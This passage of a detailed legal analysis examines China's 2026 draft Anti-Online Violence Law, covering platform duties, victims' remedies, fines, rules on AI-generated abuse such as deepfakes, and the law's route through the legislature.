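Article 16 also has a gap that looks like a drafting slip. Its removal duty applies to "online violence information", but Article 2 uses that term only for insults, rumours and similar content, and puts doxing and harassment in separate groups. Read literally, the duty would not require a platform to remove a post containing only someone's phone number. The victim could still demand its removal under Article 18, and other laws protect personal information, but an attack can do most of its damage before the victim finds the post.

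Article 17 requires platforms to save abusive content along with the number of views, comments and reposts, and to prominently display a tool for quickly collecting evidence. A defamation case may depend on how many people viewed or reposted the material, which a victim who saves only a screenshot may be unable to prove. Article 19 adds a duty to refute false or misleading abuse, and Article 20 requires platforms to lower the credit rating of accounts involved in online violence.

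Article 21 requires platforms with a huge number of users, or a significant influence on them, to also set up a rapid-response system, regularly assess the risk of online violence and publish a yearly report. In the Conventus Law article, Kenneth Zhou compared this with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which also places extra duties on very large platforms. Article 21 gives no user threshold, whereas China's regulation on network data security defines a large platform as one with at least 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly active users. Article 21 also does not list what the yearly report must contain, so a company could publish the number of posts it deleted and leave out the number it deleted by mistake.

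Users can appeal under Article 22 if a platform restricts or suspends their account over online violence. The platform must give its reasons, explain how to challenge the decision, review any appeal promptly and lift the restriction immediately if the appeal succeeds. The article sets no deadline in days and leaves the review to the company that made the decision. It also refers to measures against accounts, so users may have no appeal under it if the platform removes a single comment or quietly stops recommending their posts.

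### Influencers, agencies and helpers

Article 33 forbids people who run influential public accounts from using their influence to commit, organise or incite online violence. They must also manage the comments under their posts and the content of their groups. In the Beijing Internet Court case, the man insulted by a blogger's followers had to sue for a remedy. Under the draft, the regulator could also act against an influencer who let followers attack someone, whether or not the target sued.

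The duty to manage comments could be heavy for a popular account. No individual can read 50,000 comments overnight, so the safest response would be to turn comments off. Article 33 does not set a follower count for "considerable" influence, which leaves a moderately successful food blogger unsure whether it applies.

Many influencers work with talent agencies, known in China as multi-channel networks, which sign up large numbers of accounts and distribute their content. If an agency discovers that one of its accounts is engaged in online violence, Article 34 requires it to respond with measures such as warning the account, suspending its earnings or ending its contract. If the agency took part in or encouraged the attack, platforms must act against both the agency and the accounts, up to removal and blacklisting, and report to the CAC's provincial office.

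Article 32 forbids anyone to knowingly help an attacker by providing web hosting, advertising or payment services, or by illegally supplying personal information, phone cards or online accounts. The knowledge requirement should protect a hosting company that is unaware of what a customer is doing. Li Huaisheng, who directs an institute of internet law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV that the draft would hold helpers liable as accomplices.

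### What victims can ask of courts and police

Article 37 of the draft applies the Civil Code's personality-rights injunction to online violence. A victim can apply to a local court where they live, where the other party lives or does business, or where the infringement took place. The court must accept the application. If the victim is a child, lacks legal capacity or cannot apply because of threats, a guardian, relative, school, women's federation or neighbourhood committee, among others, can apply on their behalf. The police must help enforce the injunction.

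Yicai called Article 37 a highlight of the draft. The choice of courts means that a victim in Gansu would not have to travel to a court in Beijing. Zhu Wei complained in Xinmin Weekly that judges would not grant these injunctions, and Article 37 does not oblige them to grant the applications they accept. It also sets no deadline for a ruling, whereas China's Anti-Domestic Violence Law gives courts 72 hours to decide on a protection order, or 24 hours in an emergency.

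Article 37 may make injunctions harder to obtain because it adds a condition that the Civil Code does not have. The platform must have failed to take the necessary measures required by law. This reserves courts for cases that platforms mishandle, which makes sense if a platform can remove a post within an hour. But a victim whose platform deletes each post while the attacker keeps writing new ones may not meet the condition. Such a victim should still be able to seek an injunction under the Civil Code, unless judges come to treat Article 37 as the only route for online violence.

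Article 41 makes a small but useful change to private prosecution. A court may already ask the police for help when a victim has real difficulty producing evidence. The draft requires the court to ask, though the judge still decides whether the difficulty is real. The court must also promptly accept any private prosecution that meets the conditions, according to *反网络暴力法向社会公开征求意见* (2026), a Legal Daily report. Prosecutors may support minors, disabled people and some other groups in bringing lawsuits.

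The police must respond promptly when a victim reports that an attack has put them in physical danger (Article 26), and must tell victims when a case is suitable for private prosecution (Article 39). In criminal cases, the police must also find out where the attackers got the victim's personal information (Article 24), which could lead to the people who sold it.

Article 40 creates a written warning (告诫书) for cases too minor for a police penalty. The warning identifies the abuser, describes what happened, forbids further online violence and explains the legal consequences. Its wording closely follows that of the Anti-Domestic Violence Law, which has a similar warning for people who mistreat family members. Li Huaisheng told CCTV that the new warning closes a gap, since minor abuse would now lead to a warning and serious abuse would lead to a punishment.

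Until now, the police have often only "criticised and educated" people in minor cases. A written warning would give them a record to consult if the same person attacked someone again. The police would also be finding, without a court hearing, that the recipient had committed online violence, and Article 40 does not provide a way to contest the warning. The police "may" issue a warning but do not have to, so a victim cannot insist on one.

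### Fines and joint liability

The fines for platforms and influencers come from Yicai's account of the draft, and those for individual staff from CMS.

| Who | Maximum fine | Other possible penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Network service provider | 2 million yuan, or 10 million if the consequences are especially serious | Warning, confiscation of illegal gains, suspension of business, closure of the website or app, loss of licence |
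| Staff directly responsible | 1 million yuan | None listed |
| Operator of an influential public account | 500,000 yuan, with a minimum of 100,000 if the authorities impose a fine | Warning, removal of followers, loss of earnings, closure of the account, ban on registering again |

The maximum fine of 10 million yuan is far above the fines departmental rules could impose, but the amended Cybersecurity Law already sets the same maximum for platforms that fail to remove banned information. The draft can add most in areas the Cybersecurity Law barely covers, such as warning users that they are under attack or giving them a way to save evidence.

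Yin proposed a fine that rises with a platform's revenue, because a fixed maximum does little to deter the largest companies. A company with annual revenue of 100 billion yuan takes in 10 million yuan in less than an hour. China has a precedent in the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 5% of annual turnover in serious cases, or 5 billion yuan for the same company. A company facing such a fine might delete anything that looked remotely hostile. Losing a licence or an app would already hurt a large platform far more than a 10 million yuan fine, if the authorities were willing to impose that penalty.

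Yin also asked for a clearer standard for "serious circumstances" and better links to the Criminal Law and the law on police penalties. The draft calls for heavier punishment of people who organise, plan, incite or assist online violence, according to CCTV's *预防惩治网络暴力 国家网信办公开征求意见* (2026). It also calls for heavier punishment of attacks on minors and disabled people, which the 2023 Guiding Opinions already single out.

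The draft lets victims claim compensation for emotional harm, though courts were already awarding it, as in Cheng's case over the AI-generated pictures. Under Article 54, a platform shares liability with an abusive user if the platform knew or should have known about the abuse and failed to act, which is almost the same rule as in the Civil Code.

Article 25 requires platforms to support official inspections and requests for evidence. In the Conventus Law article, Kenneth Zhou argued that this duty and Article 54 together give companies a strong reason to open user data and internal records to the Chinese authorities. For a US-based company, that could conflict with American rules on exports, sanctions or disclosure. Zhou also saw a possible conflict with China's own limits on sending data abroad. A company that keeps its Chinese users' data in China avoids part of the problem, but its headquarters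 may still hold the internal records.

### The draft beside the 2024 Provisions

| | 2024 Provisions | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Departmental rules | Statute, if lawmakers adopt it |
| Who is protected | Individuals | Individuals and organisations |
| Trigger | Abusive content about a person, including harmful content that breaks no law | Concentrated or sustained conduct that infringes lawful rights, including doxing and harassment |
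| Platform duties | Identity checks, warning models, removal, message settings, evidence tools | Similar duties, with a separate tier for the largest platforms |
| Remedies | Mainly complaints and tools on the platform | Platform tools, injunctions, police warnings, help with private prosecution, compensation |
| Penalties | Mostly those in other laws and regulations | Its own fines of up to 10 million yuan, suspension of business and loss of licence |

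The draft defines online violence more narrowly than the 2024 Provisions in one respect, because it requires an infringement of someone's rights. This may make little difference to platforms, since the Provisions could remain in force alongside the new law.

### Telling abuse from a quarrel

Legal staff from Douyin, China's largest short-video platform, raised the problem of defining online violence at a seminar on the planned law in late 2024, Yicai reported. They said that online violence was hard to separate from reasonable criticism, that it could look much like an ordinary online dispute, and that there was no clear standard for how large an attack had to be.

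Yin accepted that platforms struggle with the volume of content, unpredictable recommendation algorithms and coordination with one another, but argued that the draft requires them to manage risk systematically, not to guarantee that no abuse gets through. Yin expected compliance to cost more at first but to reduce lawsuits and reputational damage in the long run. This argument addresses cost, but even a well-run system needs a rule for telling a critic from an abuser. Article 15 leaves that rule to classification standards that the CAC and other agencies are to write and each platform must then adapt to its own service.

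In June 2026 Douyin automated more of this work by introducing an AI agent that looks for attacks without waiting for reports, according to GMT8 Press' *Douyin launches AI anti-cyberbullying initiative* (2026). In one example, a comment section was full of the question "Has it been seven days?", which seems harmless but was apparently aimed at a particular user. It probably alludes to the seventh day after a death, which Chinese families traditionally mark. The number of potential victims the system identified each day nearly doubled. That suggests software can catch coded abuse that a list of banned words would miss, but the figure does not show how many were really under attack.

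Yin was also uneasy about the fairly abstract phrases "inciting hatred" and "stirring up antagonism" in Article 2, and wanted later rules or a judicial interpretation to separate ordinary opinion from inflammatory attacks. "Stirring up antagonism" is more worrying for free speech, because much political argument sets one group against another, such as a post that accuses employers of cheating migrant workers. The post would still have to infringe someone's rights to count as online violence, but a moderator with a few seconds to decide may look only at its tone.

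The 2023 Guiding Opinions exempt harsh criticism that stops short of wanton abuse, but the draft's definition and its chapter on platforms contain no such exemption. Li Huaisheng similarly told CCTV that even people with one-sided views should avoid wanton abuse, malicious disparagement and invented facts. Writing the exemption into the law would give platforms a reason to leave harsh criticism online and give users a rule to cite when they appeal.

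Yin also thought the draft did too little about the many people who join an attack without organising it. Li Huaisheng was more optimistic, telling CCTV that heavier punishment for organisers would end the belief that the law does not punish a crowd. Heavier punishment should worry organisers, but it gives little reason for concern to someone who adds one cruel comment to 10,000 others. Li Bencan, who has proposed adding up each participant's posts, would also treat any online insult or defamation as "serious" under the Criminal Law. Victims would then not have to prove thousands of views, but many ordinary online arguments would be more likely to end up in criminal court.

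## AI-generated abuse in the draft: what is new and what is taken over

The main AI rules in the Cyberspace Administration of China's draft are in Articles 8, 13 and 31. Article 31(4) bans anyone from using AI to commit online violence, and the third paragraph of Article 13 requires platforms to guard against such abuse. Article 8 and the first paragraph of Article 13 concern using AI to detect abuse. Nearly all of these clauses have a recognisable source in older rules.

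| Clause in the draft | Closest earlier rule | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8: the state encourages anti-abuse technology, technical standards and the use of AI | Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, on state support for AI | Extends it to online violence, without a duty for anyone |
| Article 13, first paragraph: platforms detect abuse with AI and human review | 2024 Provisions | Repeats it in a statute |
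| Article 13, third paragraph: platforms guard against AI-made abuse | Review duties in the deep synthesis and generative AI rules | Extends them from AI services to network service providers |
| Same paragraph: platforms apply the labelling rules | Labelling Measures | Repeats them by reference |
| Same paragraph: platforms improve their ability to trace abuse | A purpose in the January 2022 deep synthesis draft, missing from the final text | Revives it as a duty |
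| Same paragraph: platforms act, trace and report when they find a risk of AI-made abuse | Duties to act and report on finding illegal content | Moves the duty to an earlier stage and adds tracing |
| Article 31(4): nobody may use AI synthesis for online violence | 2020 content rules, Article 23; deep synthesis Provisions, Article 6 | Mostly repeats them |
| Article 31(4): nobody may use personalised pushing for online violence | 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms | No match as a named means of online violence |

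### The ban on using AI for online violence

Article 31(4) covers anyone who uses "generation and synthesis, personalised pushing and other AI technologies" to make, copy, publish or spread abusive information. Article 6 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's deep synthesis Provisions already forbids people to use deep synthesis services to do the same four things with information that higher laws prohibit, or to infringe other people's rights in ways those laws prohibit. Han Kun noted in August 2022, when the Provisions were still a draft, that the rules on content, recommendation algorithms and online audio and video already had general clauses on synthetic content. A person who posts a defamatory deepfake therefore already breaks several rules.

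The draft, however, covers AI "technologies", whereas the 2022 ban covers deep synthesis "services". The change could matter for a man who runs a downloaded model on his own computer to make fake nudes of a neighbour, since he is certainly using the technology but not obviously using anyone's service. The 2020 content rules also referred to technologies, but they are only departmental rules, not a law.

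The mention of personalised pushing, meaning software that chooses what each user sees, is more unusual. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms list it next to generation and synthesis as a type of algorithm, and the drafters probably took the pair from there. Most attackers do not control a platform's recommendation software, but they can often pay to promote a post. A man who pays to show a humiliating video of his former wife to people in her home town is arguably using personalised pushing to spread abuse, even if he filmed the video with an ordinary camera.

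It is less clear whether the clause also applies to a platform whose software shows an abusive post to a million people without an employee choosing to do so. Article 31 forbids people to "commit" online violence by the listed means, which suggests someone taking part in an attack. The second paragraph of Article 13 separately requires platforms to stop recommending such material. But Article 31(4), unlike Article 32's ban on helping attackers, does not require knowledge, so a regulator could argue that it covers the platform too.

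Article 31(2) may be more useful than the AI clause against attacks by automated accounts. It bans using multiple accounts to produce fake comments, votes and reviews, and the authorities would not have to prove that AI was running the accounts.

### What the AI paragraph of Article 13 asks of platforms

The third paragraph of Article 13 adds to the general monitoring duties in the first two. It requires network service providers to strengthen their defences against AI-generated abuse, apply the labelling rules and improve their ability to trace abusive information. If a provider finds a risk that someone is using AI for online violence, it must take "corresponding measures", trace the information and report to the authorities.

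The draft creates no new kind of label. Because it refers to the "relevant state rules", the statutory duty would change whenever the CAC changed the Labelling Measures. Lawyers differ on how much the AI duties matter. In the Conventus Law article, Kenneth Zhou argued that they extend beyond the draft's stated subject, online abuse, and that companies would have to check their general moderation systems against its tracing requirements. CMS described the paragraph more narrowly, as a duty to comply with the existing requirements for synthetic content and improve traceability.

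CMS's reading is closer to the wording, but Zhou makes a good practical point. An app adds a label when it generates a picture, before anyone knows whether the picture will be used for abuse. A duty to label pictures to help trace abuse therefore has to cover harmless ones too. Zhou also linked Article 13 to the rules on training data, which is harder to follow because Article 13 does not mention training data.

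Article 13 also brings back tracing (溯源), which the CAC had dropped as a stated purpose from the final deep synthesis Provisions. It requires platforms to trace content they may have had no part in making, but does not define how far they must trace it. A platform can find the first account that uploaded a video to its service. To find out who made the video in another company's app, it needs that company's records, and Article 13 does not oblige the company to hand them over. The authorities could request them under Article 25, so in practice the platform would probably pass the trace to the regulator or the police, who would continue it with the app company.

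### A duty that begins with a risk

Under the older AI rules, a company generally has to act and report once it finds illegal content. The draft's AI paragraph applies as soon as the platform finds a risk, which could be a crude face swap with 40 views and a few hostile comments.

The draft is also stricter about AI at this stage than about ordinary abuse. For ordinary abuse, a platform has to report a risk only if interest in the material rises sharply, or in similar circumstances. The AI paragraph has no such condition. If ten people type insults about a shopkeeper and the posts get little attention, the platform does not have to report the risk, but it may have to if one of them posts an AI-generated picture of the shopkeeper as a rat. Once a platform finds actual online violence information, Article 16 requires a report whether or not anyone used AI.

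The draft still ties some duties to technology as well as harm, since the AI paragraph requires both a risk of online violence and the use of AI. A platform therefore still has to work out how someone made a picture, which was already a weakness of the deep synthesis rules. Treating AI separately makes some sense, because one person can make hundreds of convincing fakes in an evening and a warning triggered only by traffic may come too late. But the typed insults may hurt the shopkeeper just as badly.

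Yin Bo, a law professor interviewed by Yicai, supported early intervention and wanted the law to go further, arguing that a law with this title should focus on warnings and prompt action as well as on punishment afterwards. The drawback is that platforms would send the authorities reports about people who may have done nothing unlawful. For example, an AI cartoon of a mayor carries some risk of turning into an attack, and a cautious company has little reason to wait to find out whether it does before reporting it.

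### What rank and fines would add

In January 2026 Han Kun pointed out that China had no dedicated AI statute, so the rules on AI companions had to rely on more general laws. The draft would not fill that gap, but it would put AI duties for platforms into a statute. Existing statutes already touch on the subject in places. The Civil Code bans forged likenesses, and the amended Cybersecurity Law mainly adds state support for AI, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Neither law requires platforms to look for AI-generated abuse.

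The January 2026 draft cybercrime law includes a duty to deal promptly with unlabelled AI-generated content, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment*. If lawmakers pass that bill first, part of the labelling duty in Article 13 of the online violence draft will already have statutory backing.

The draft law's higher legal rank matters most for fines. Redian News carried a report that the July 2023 draft of the online violence Provisions would have fined platforms up to 200,000 yuan, compared with up to 10 million in the 2026 draft. Yicai reports that platforms could be fined for breaking the "relevant provisions" but does not link the fines to particular duties, so its account leaves unclear whether a platform could be fined for failing to trace a deepfake that it had promptly removed. A regulator would have trouble proving such a failure anyway,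 because Article 13 sets no standard for a successful trace.

The paragraph could also affect civil cases under the joint liability rule in Article 54. A company with a legal duty to monitor for AI-generated abuse would find it harder to argue that it had no reason to notice a fake video that had spread widely on its service. Yin told Yicai that under the monitoring duty, platforms could no longer avoid responsibility by calling their technology neutral.

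The draft appears to change little for people who make AI-generated fakes. Under the 2023 Guiding Opinions, using AI is already a ground for heavier punishment. The Cyberspace Administration of China's summary of the draft says heavier punishment is for people who organise, plan, incite or help with online violence, and it does not list the use of AI as a separate ground.

### A sexual deepfake at a school

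Suppose three 15-year-old boys use a Chinese face-swapping app to put a classmate's face into a sexual video. They post it in several chat groups, and over the next three days other pupils repost it and add comments. Existing rules already give many people duties in this situation, and the draft would give some of them more.

| Who | Duties under the rules in force | What the draft would add |
|---|---|---|
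| App company | Verify the boys' identities, review uploads and results, label the video, act on illegal content and report it | The duties in Article 13, if the company counts as a network service provider |
| Chat platform | Check for labels, run warning models, remove the video when it finds it, respond to the girl's notice | Act, trace and report at the stage of risk; help her turn on protections; save the video with its view and repost counts |
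| School | Stop bullying and involve the parents | Take preventive measures and provide psychological crisis support for online violence specifically |
| Police | Investigate, and penalise the boys where the law allows | Issue a written warning if there is no police penalty |
| Court | Hear a claim for damages or an application for an injunction | Accept an application from her school or a relative if she cannot apply herself |

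The app company has the first chance to prevent the harm, and the draft may change nothing at that stage. If the app's filters miss the video, the chat platform has the next chance. Under the draft, it would have to respond when it found a risk that the boys were using AI to attack the girl. Because she is a minor, Article 14 would require the platform to report the risk even if the boys had only typed insults, so in her case the AI paragraph mainly adds the tracing.

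Finding the risk may be the hardest part, since the video is in private groups. The monitoring duty in Article 13 has no exception for private groups. The platform either scans teenagers' private conversations for abuse, which intrudes on their privacy, or learns about the video when somebody complains. Under Article 36 anyone may complain, including a friend who saw the video before the girl did. The platform must give priority to complaints involving minors and tell the person who complained what it did. Article 18 also lets a user under attack demand removal. If the girl has no account on the platform, she can rely on Article 36 or the Civil Code.

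China's Law on the Protection of Minors already covers much of this for children. It lets a bullied child or the child's parents ask a platform to remove online bullying, and it requires schools to stop bullying and inform the parents. Article 28 of the draft is more specific about online violence and applies when a school discovers that a pupil is a victim or an attacker.

The boys' ages limit their criminal liability. In China people generally become criminally responsible at 16, and insult is not one of the exceptions for younger teenagers. The written warning in Article 40 is therefore more useful here than it would be against adults, because it is meant for cases in which the police impose no penalty. The girl could still sue, with support from prosecutors. Xinhua reported that the draft provides for compensation when online violence causes serious mental harm. Under the Civil Code,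 the boys' parents would normally have to pay it.

She still could not demand the result of the platform's trace, which the platform reports to the authorities. "Immediately" and "promptly" have no limit in hours. The chapter on platforms does not require companies to share a known abusive video's digital fingerprint, a code that would let another platform recognise the same file. She may therefore have to start again each time the video appears elsewhere. The chapter also gives her no right to make the app company stop its model from producing more.

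### If the boys post one picture once

If a boy posts a single fake picture of a girl in one group and nobody reposts it, the case may fall outside the draft's definition. Article 2 requires concentrated or sustained activity, and one post is neither in the ordinary sense of the words. People at her school might still know about the picture within hours, and her humiliation would not depend on how many times he had posted it.

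Article 13 partly covers this case because it applies to a risk of online violence. A sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl is very likely to spread, so the platform could treat the first post as such a risk before the attack becomes "concentrated". But the AI paragraph requires only "corresponding measures", which need not include removal. The clearer removal duty in Article 16 and the user's right in Article 18 apply only once online violence is under way.

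She would therefore do better to rely on older rules. The Civil Code forbids forging her likeness, however many posts are involved, and lets her send the platform a notice. The 2020 content rules ban insulting and pornographic material in any quantity.

### If the picture has no label

Suppose the boy makes the picture at home with an open model, which anyone can download and run. He adds no label, and no company verified his name, reviewed his prompt or kept a log. Article 31(4) still applies to him because it covers the technology itself.

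Tracing can still work to some extent. If he uploads the picture from his own account, the platform can identify him without a label, because Article 12 requires real names. A label matters more when the uploader did not make the picture, for example when he sends it to a friend over a foreign messaging app and the friend posts it in the school group. The platform can then trace the picture only as far as the friend, unless the friend says who sent it. The police could also examine their phones, which a platform cannot do.

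The missing label causes another problem, because the AI paragraph applies only when the platform finds that someone may be using AI, and detectors are weak on partly altered pictures such as face swaps. If a platform's software recognised 55% of abusive face swaps as AI-made and 80% as abusive, and the two kinds of error were unrelated, it would identify only about 44% as AI-made abuse. A platform that misses the AI but notices the abuse must still follow the second paragraph of Article 13, but it would not do the extra tracing and reporting. That duty ought to cover people who remove labels on purpose.

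### Whether the makers of AI models have duties

The platform chapter repeatedly refers to "network service providers" without specifying whether the term includes companies that offer image generators. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration closes consultation on Anti-Cyber Violence Law* lists the regulated businesses as internet and telecom services and platforms for user-generated content, but not AI developers. The database's classification has no legal force. Zhou's article, by contrast, discusses the draft's consequences for "multinational AI platforms".

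There is a reasonable argument for including image apps. Article 13 covers the use of AI to make abusive information as well as to spread it, and the company that runs the generator is best placed to stop it being made. An online face-swapping app also provides a service over a network in the plain meaning of the words. But many of the chapter's other duties fit such an app badly, because it may have no comments to turn off, reposts to count or recommendations to stop.

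The draft applies less directly to a company that only builds a model and supplies it to others. Such a company might be liable under Article 32 if it knew that a customer was attacking people and continued to help. That article mainly lists services such as hosting, storage and payment, but it also covers "other" forms of support. A developer who publishes a model's files for anyone to download will rarely know about a particular attack. The draft's platform chapter has no equivalent of the duty in the generative AI Measures to correct a model that has produced illegal content, but those Measures would apply to public AI services alongside the new law.

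Some Chinese scholars have proposed a more direct approach. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft by Zhang and Yang that circulated among legal scholars in 2024, lists situations in which AI developers, providers or users would be liable for misuse. Such rules probably belong in a general AI law rather than a law on online violence, since people can also use the same model for fraud or forgery. But until lawmakers pass a general AI law, the student's strongest claims are against the people who made and spread the picture and the platform that carried it, even if a company sold the tool with this use in mind.

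### Using AI to find abuse

Article 8 only encourages using AI against online violence, so the obligation on platforms comes from the first paragraph of Article 13. Liu Yanhong argued in 2023 that law and technology needed to work together to control online violence. A large platform probably could not watch for attacks by hand.

According to GMT8 Press, the system Douyin introduced in June 2026 combines an AI agent, a model for recognising abuse, another for judging it, and human staff, who can also contact people at risk. The agent can analyse what is happening to a person across many comments, which is necessary for detecting coded abuse.

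Douyin nearly doubled the number of potential victims it identified, which could mean that it found more real victims or that it lowered its threshold. To judge the system, outsiders would need its false-alarm rate and the number of victims it missed. The yearly reports that Article 21 requires from the largest platforms would be a natural place for both figures, though the article does not require them.

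At this scale, software with a small error rate can still wrongly flag many comments. Suppose that one comment in 1,000 is abusive, and that the software catches 90% of abusive comments while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Out of a million comments, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 19,980. Only about 4% of the flagged comments would be abusive, so if staff approved every flag, nearly all of the people they acted against would have done nothing wrong. These figures are invented, and a system that examines whole conversations may do far better, but the example shows why human review cannot be a formality.

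Some of the mistakes come from the nature of online attacks. Li Bencan observed that they consist largely of emotional messages that are individually barely unlawful, if at all. The same joke about a film star's divorce can be part of an attack or just a joke. A better model can recognise irony and follow a conversation, but it still needs a rule on how much mockery a person has to tolerate, which the draft leaves to later standards.

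A detector that looks for altered faces and hostile reactions is especially likely to flag satire made with AI, which often puts a recognisable face in an absurd or humiliating situation. Suppose an artist posts an AI video of a property developer selling flats made of cardboard, and buyers of the developer's unfinished flats share it with angry comments. The developer is an organisation that the draft protects, the video is synthetic and the comments are concentrated. The video may well be lawful criticism, but under Article 13 the platform could already have stopped recommending it, traced the artist's account and reported the matter to the authorities. If the platform also restricted the account, the artist could appeal that restriction under Article 22, but the article provides no appeal against the report.

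## From public comment toward adoption

The draft is not yet binding. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wrote it, but only the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee can make it law. Officials and lawmakers can rewrite any article before the law is passed, and they have no deadline.

### How the law reached the agenda

In March 2023, more than three years before the draft appeared, a government official surnamed Li said that existing law on online abuse had "failed to meet the expectations of the people" and promised to work with other authorities on more complete laws, Beijing Review reported. Li said the authorities and platforms had dealt with 28.75 million items and 22,000 accounts since November 2022. The authorities could make some of the promised improvements without a new statute, and the 2023 Guiding Opinions and 2024 Provisions came before the draft law.

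Calls for a statute also came from the annual March meetings of the National People's Congress and the national political advisory body. Cao reports that lawmakers and political advisers wanted a law after the Zheng Linghua case in 2023. According to Yicai, a higher-ranking law on online violence has been a major topic of suggestions and proposals at these meetings in recent years.

Suggestions and proposals carry less weight than a formal bill, which needs the support of a whole delegation or at least 30 delegates. Changhao Wei, in *2025 Recording & Review Report* (2026), counted 226 bills in March 2026, the fewest in at least two decades. Even a bill does not start the lawmaking process by itself, because a special committee first studies it and recommends what to do. According to Xinhua, five committees' reports on the March bills were on the Standing Committee's agenda only in November.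 Delegates can therefore show demand for a law but have little control over when anyone drafts it.

By late 2024 some of the discussion had turned to how such a law would work. The seminar where Douyin's legal staff spoke took place about a year and a half before the public saw a draft. Yicai does not name the organisers, so the seminar is weak evidence that the CAC had started drafting by then.

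The NPC Standing Committee's 2026 legislative plan puts the law on the official agenda. The Council of Chairpersons, which manages the Standing Committee's work, approved the plan in principle in December 2025 and revised it on 20 April 2026. The authorities released it on 11 May with the State Council's own plan, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026).

The Standing Committee's plan has 15 bills for continued review, 19 for a first review and a group of preparatory projects. Online violence is in the preparatory group, listed as a subject for legislation rather than a named law. After naming 22 laws to write or amend, the plan adds legislation on taxation and public finance, support for agriculture, online violence and the healthy development of AI. The bodies responsible are to speed up their research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will review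 the results "as circumstances allow" (视情安排审议), with no date set.

CMS links the draft to this plan. The Cyberspace Administration of China said in its notice only that it had drafted the law in line with "relevant" legislative plans. Neither CMS nor the agency names the State Council's plan.

A preparatory project can still progress quickly. An amendment to the Lawyers Law, which is in the same group, was on the Standing Committee's agenda for August, according to Yicai's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议8月25日至28日在京举行* (2026). That agenda also included a revision of the National Defence Mobilisation Law, which the plan does not name. The plan allows such additions where the Party leadership's decisions on defence, security and other priorities require them. But lawmakers can leave a preparatory project waiting for years, as they have with the cybercrime law.

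### The consultation

The CAC drafted the law with unnamed "relevant departments". These probably included the police ministry and some of the other departments with enforcement duties under Article 6, such as those for education, civil affairs and health. The CAC published an explanatory note with the draft and took comments by email, or by post to its internet law bureau in Beijing.

The public had 30 days to comment on the draft, from 29 July to 28 August. The CAC had allowed 17 days for comment on its first draft amendment to the Cybersecurity Law in 2022 and 30 days on the next version in 2025, according to dates recorded by NPC Observer, a website that follows China's national legislature.

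USITO publicly asked its members for comments, but no submission from it is known. Yin Bo suggested changes in an interview with Yicai, and other scholars praised the draft in the press. They may also have submitted comments to the CAC. Douyin's known objections date from the 2024 seminar, before any text was public.

No rights group is known to have made a submission on the draft. The most closely related rights criticism came before it, in March 2026, when Human Rights Watch responded to the cybercrime bill and cited a UN expert's warning against laws that force companies to monitor content proactively. The same objection would apply to the monitoring duties in the online violence draft.

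In its notice, the CAC did not promise a summary of the comments, and none is known to have been published. Without one, outsiders will have to compare the next version with this one and guess why anything changed. With the deep synthesis rules, they could likewise see from the drafts that the CAC had dropped its proposed fines, but not who had asked it to.

### From the regulator to the legislature

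For a bill that comes from the government, the remaining steps are usually these:

1. The CAC revises the draft in light of the comments. It may publish a new version and ask for comments again.
2. The Ministry of Justice reviews the draft for the State Council, consults other ministries and checks the text against existing law.
3. The State Council approves the bill and submits it to the NPC Standing Committee.
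4. The Council of Chairpersons puts the bill on the agenda of a session.
5. The Standing Committee reviews the bill, usually two or three times, and normally publishes it for comment between readings.
6. The Council of Chairpersons sends the final text to a vote, in which a majority of all Standing Committee members must approve it.
7. The president signs an order publishing the law, which takes effect on the date it specifies.

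The online violence draft may not follow all of these steps. The main drafters of the Cybersecurity Law amendment were the CAC and the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, a permanent body of legal staff. The CAC worked on it under the name of a Communist Party office for internet affairs, with which it shares staff and leaders. The Council of Chairpersons, not the State Council, submitted the amendment to the Standing Committee. If the online violence draft took the same route, observers could infer little about its progress from a lack of news about State Council approval.

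On the ordinary route, the draft has to compete with other bills for the government's attention. At a press conference reported by Huanqiu, Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, said the State Council sent 60 bills to the Standing Committee between 2021 and 2025, an average of 12 a year. For 2026, Wu promised faster work on projects including a comprehensive AI law. If that work soon produces a bill, officials may have to decide which law should contain which duties on AI-generated abuse.

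A bill can change a lot before it reaches the legislature, and the public usually sees few of the changes. The draft gives new work to the courts and the police, which the CAC does not control. The top court and the police ministry have good reason to seek changes if they think the new duties are unclear or need more staff. The Ministry of Justice's review is a natural time to settle such disagreements.

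The Party leadership also has a say, although this is not a separate step in the list. The Standing Committee's 2026 plan requires lawmakers to report major legislative matters and major problems in drafting to the Party's central leadership. A dispute over an issue as sensitive as the limits of online criticism could well be reported this way.

### Readings, the vote and the effective date

At the first reading, the body that submitted the bill explains it, and members of the Standing Committee discuss it. The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee then handles the revisions, and the Legislative Affairs Commission does much of the work. *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature and Its "Invisible Legislators"* (Wei and Hu, 2018) describes the Commission's role throughout lawmaking, which includes checking bills against the constitution and explaining them to the public.

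A recent law on legal education for the public went through the usual three readings. NPC Observer's *Law on Publicity and Education on the Rule of Law* lists them in December 2024, June 2025 and September 2025. The Standing Committee asked for public comments after each of the first two readings and passed the law on 12 September, less than nine months after the first. The law took effect on 1 November.

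A new law can pass faster. The Standing Committee first reviewed a bill against cross-border corruption in late August 2026 and again in early November. On 6 November, about ten weeks after the first reading, the Council of Chairpersons sent it to a vote at the close of the session, Xinhua reported. The same vote covered a package of amendments to 15 laws that had first come before the Standing Committee that week, but lawmakers generally pass only limited changes of that kind after a single reading.

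Drafts can change substantially between readings. In its preview of the November session, Xinhua reported that the third draft of a revised Water Law put more emphasis on saving and reusing water, in response to comments. The second draft of a finance law added protections for consumers and investors and rules on online marketing. This stage would be a good time to amend the online violence draft to expressly protect harsh criticism or to define when an attack is "concentrated".

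Drafters may also have to change a bill when another law changes. A bill on public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors had to fit the new Ecological and Environmental Code, which took effect in August 2026 and has its own rules on such lawsuits. The online violence draft may need similar adjustments. It deals with private prosecution, which is governed by the Criminal Procedure Law, and the Standing Committee began reviewing amendments to that law in November. The draft also overlaps with the cybercrime bill on platform duties.

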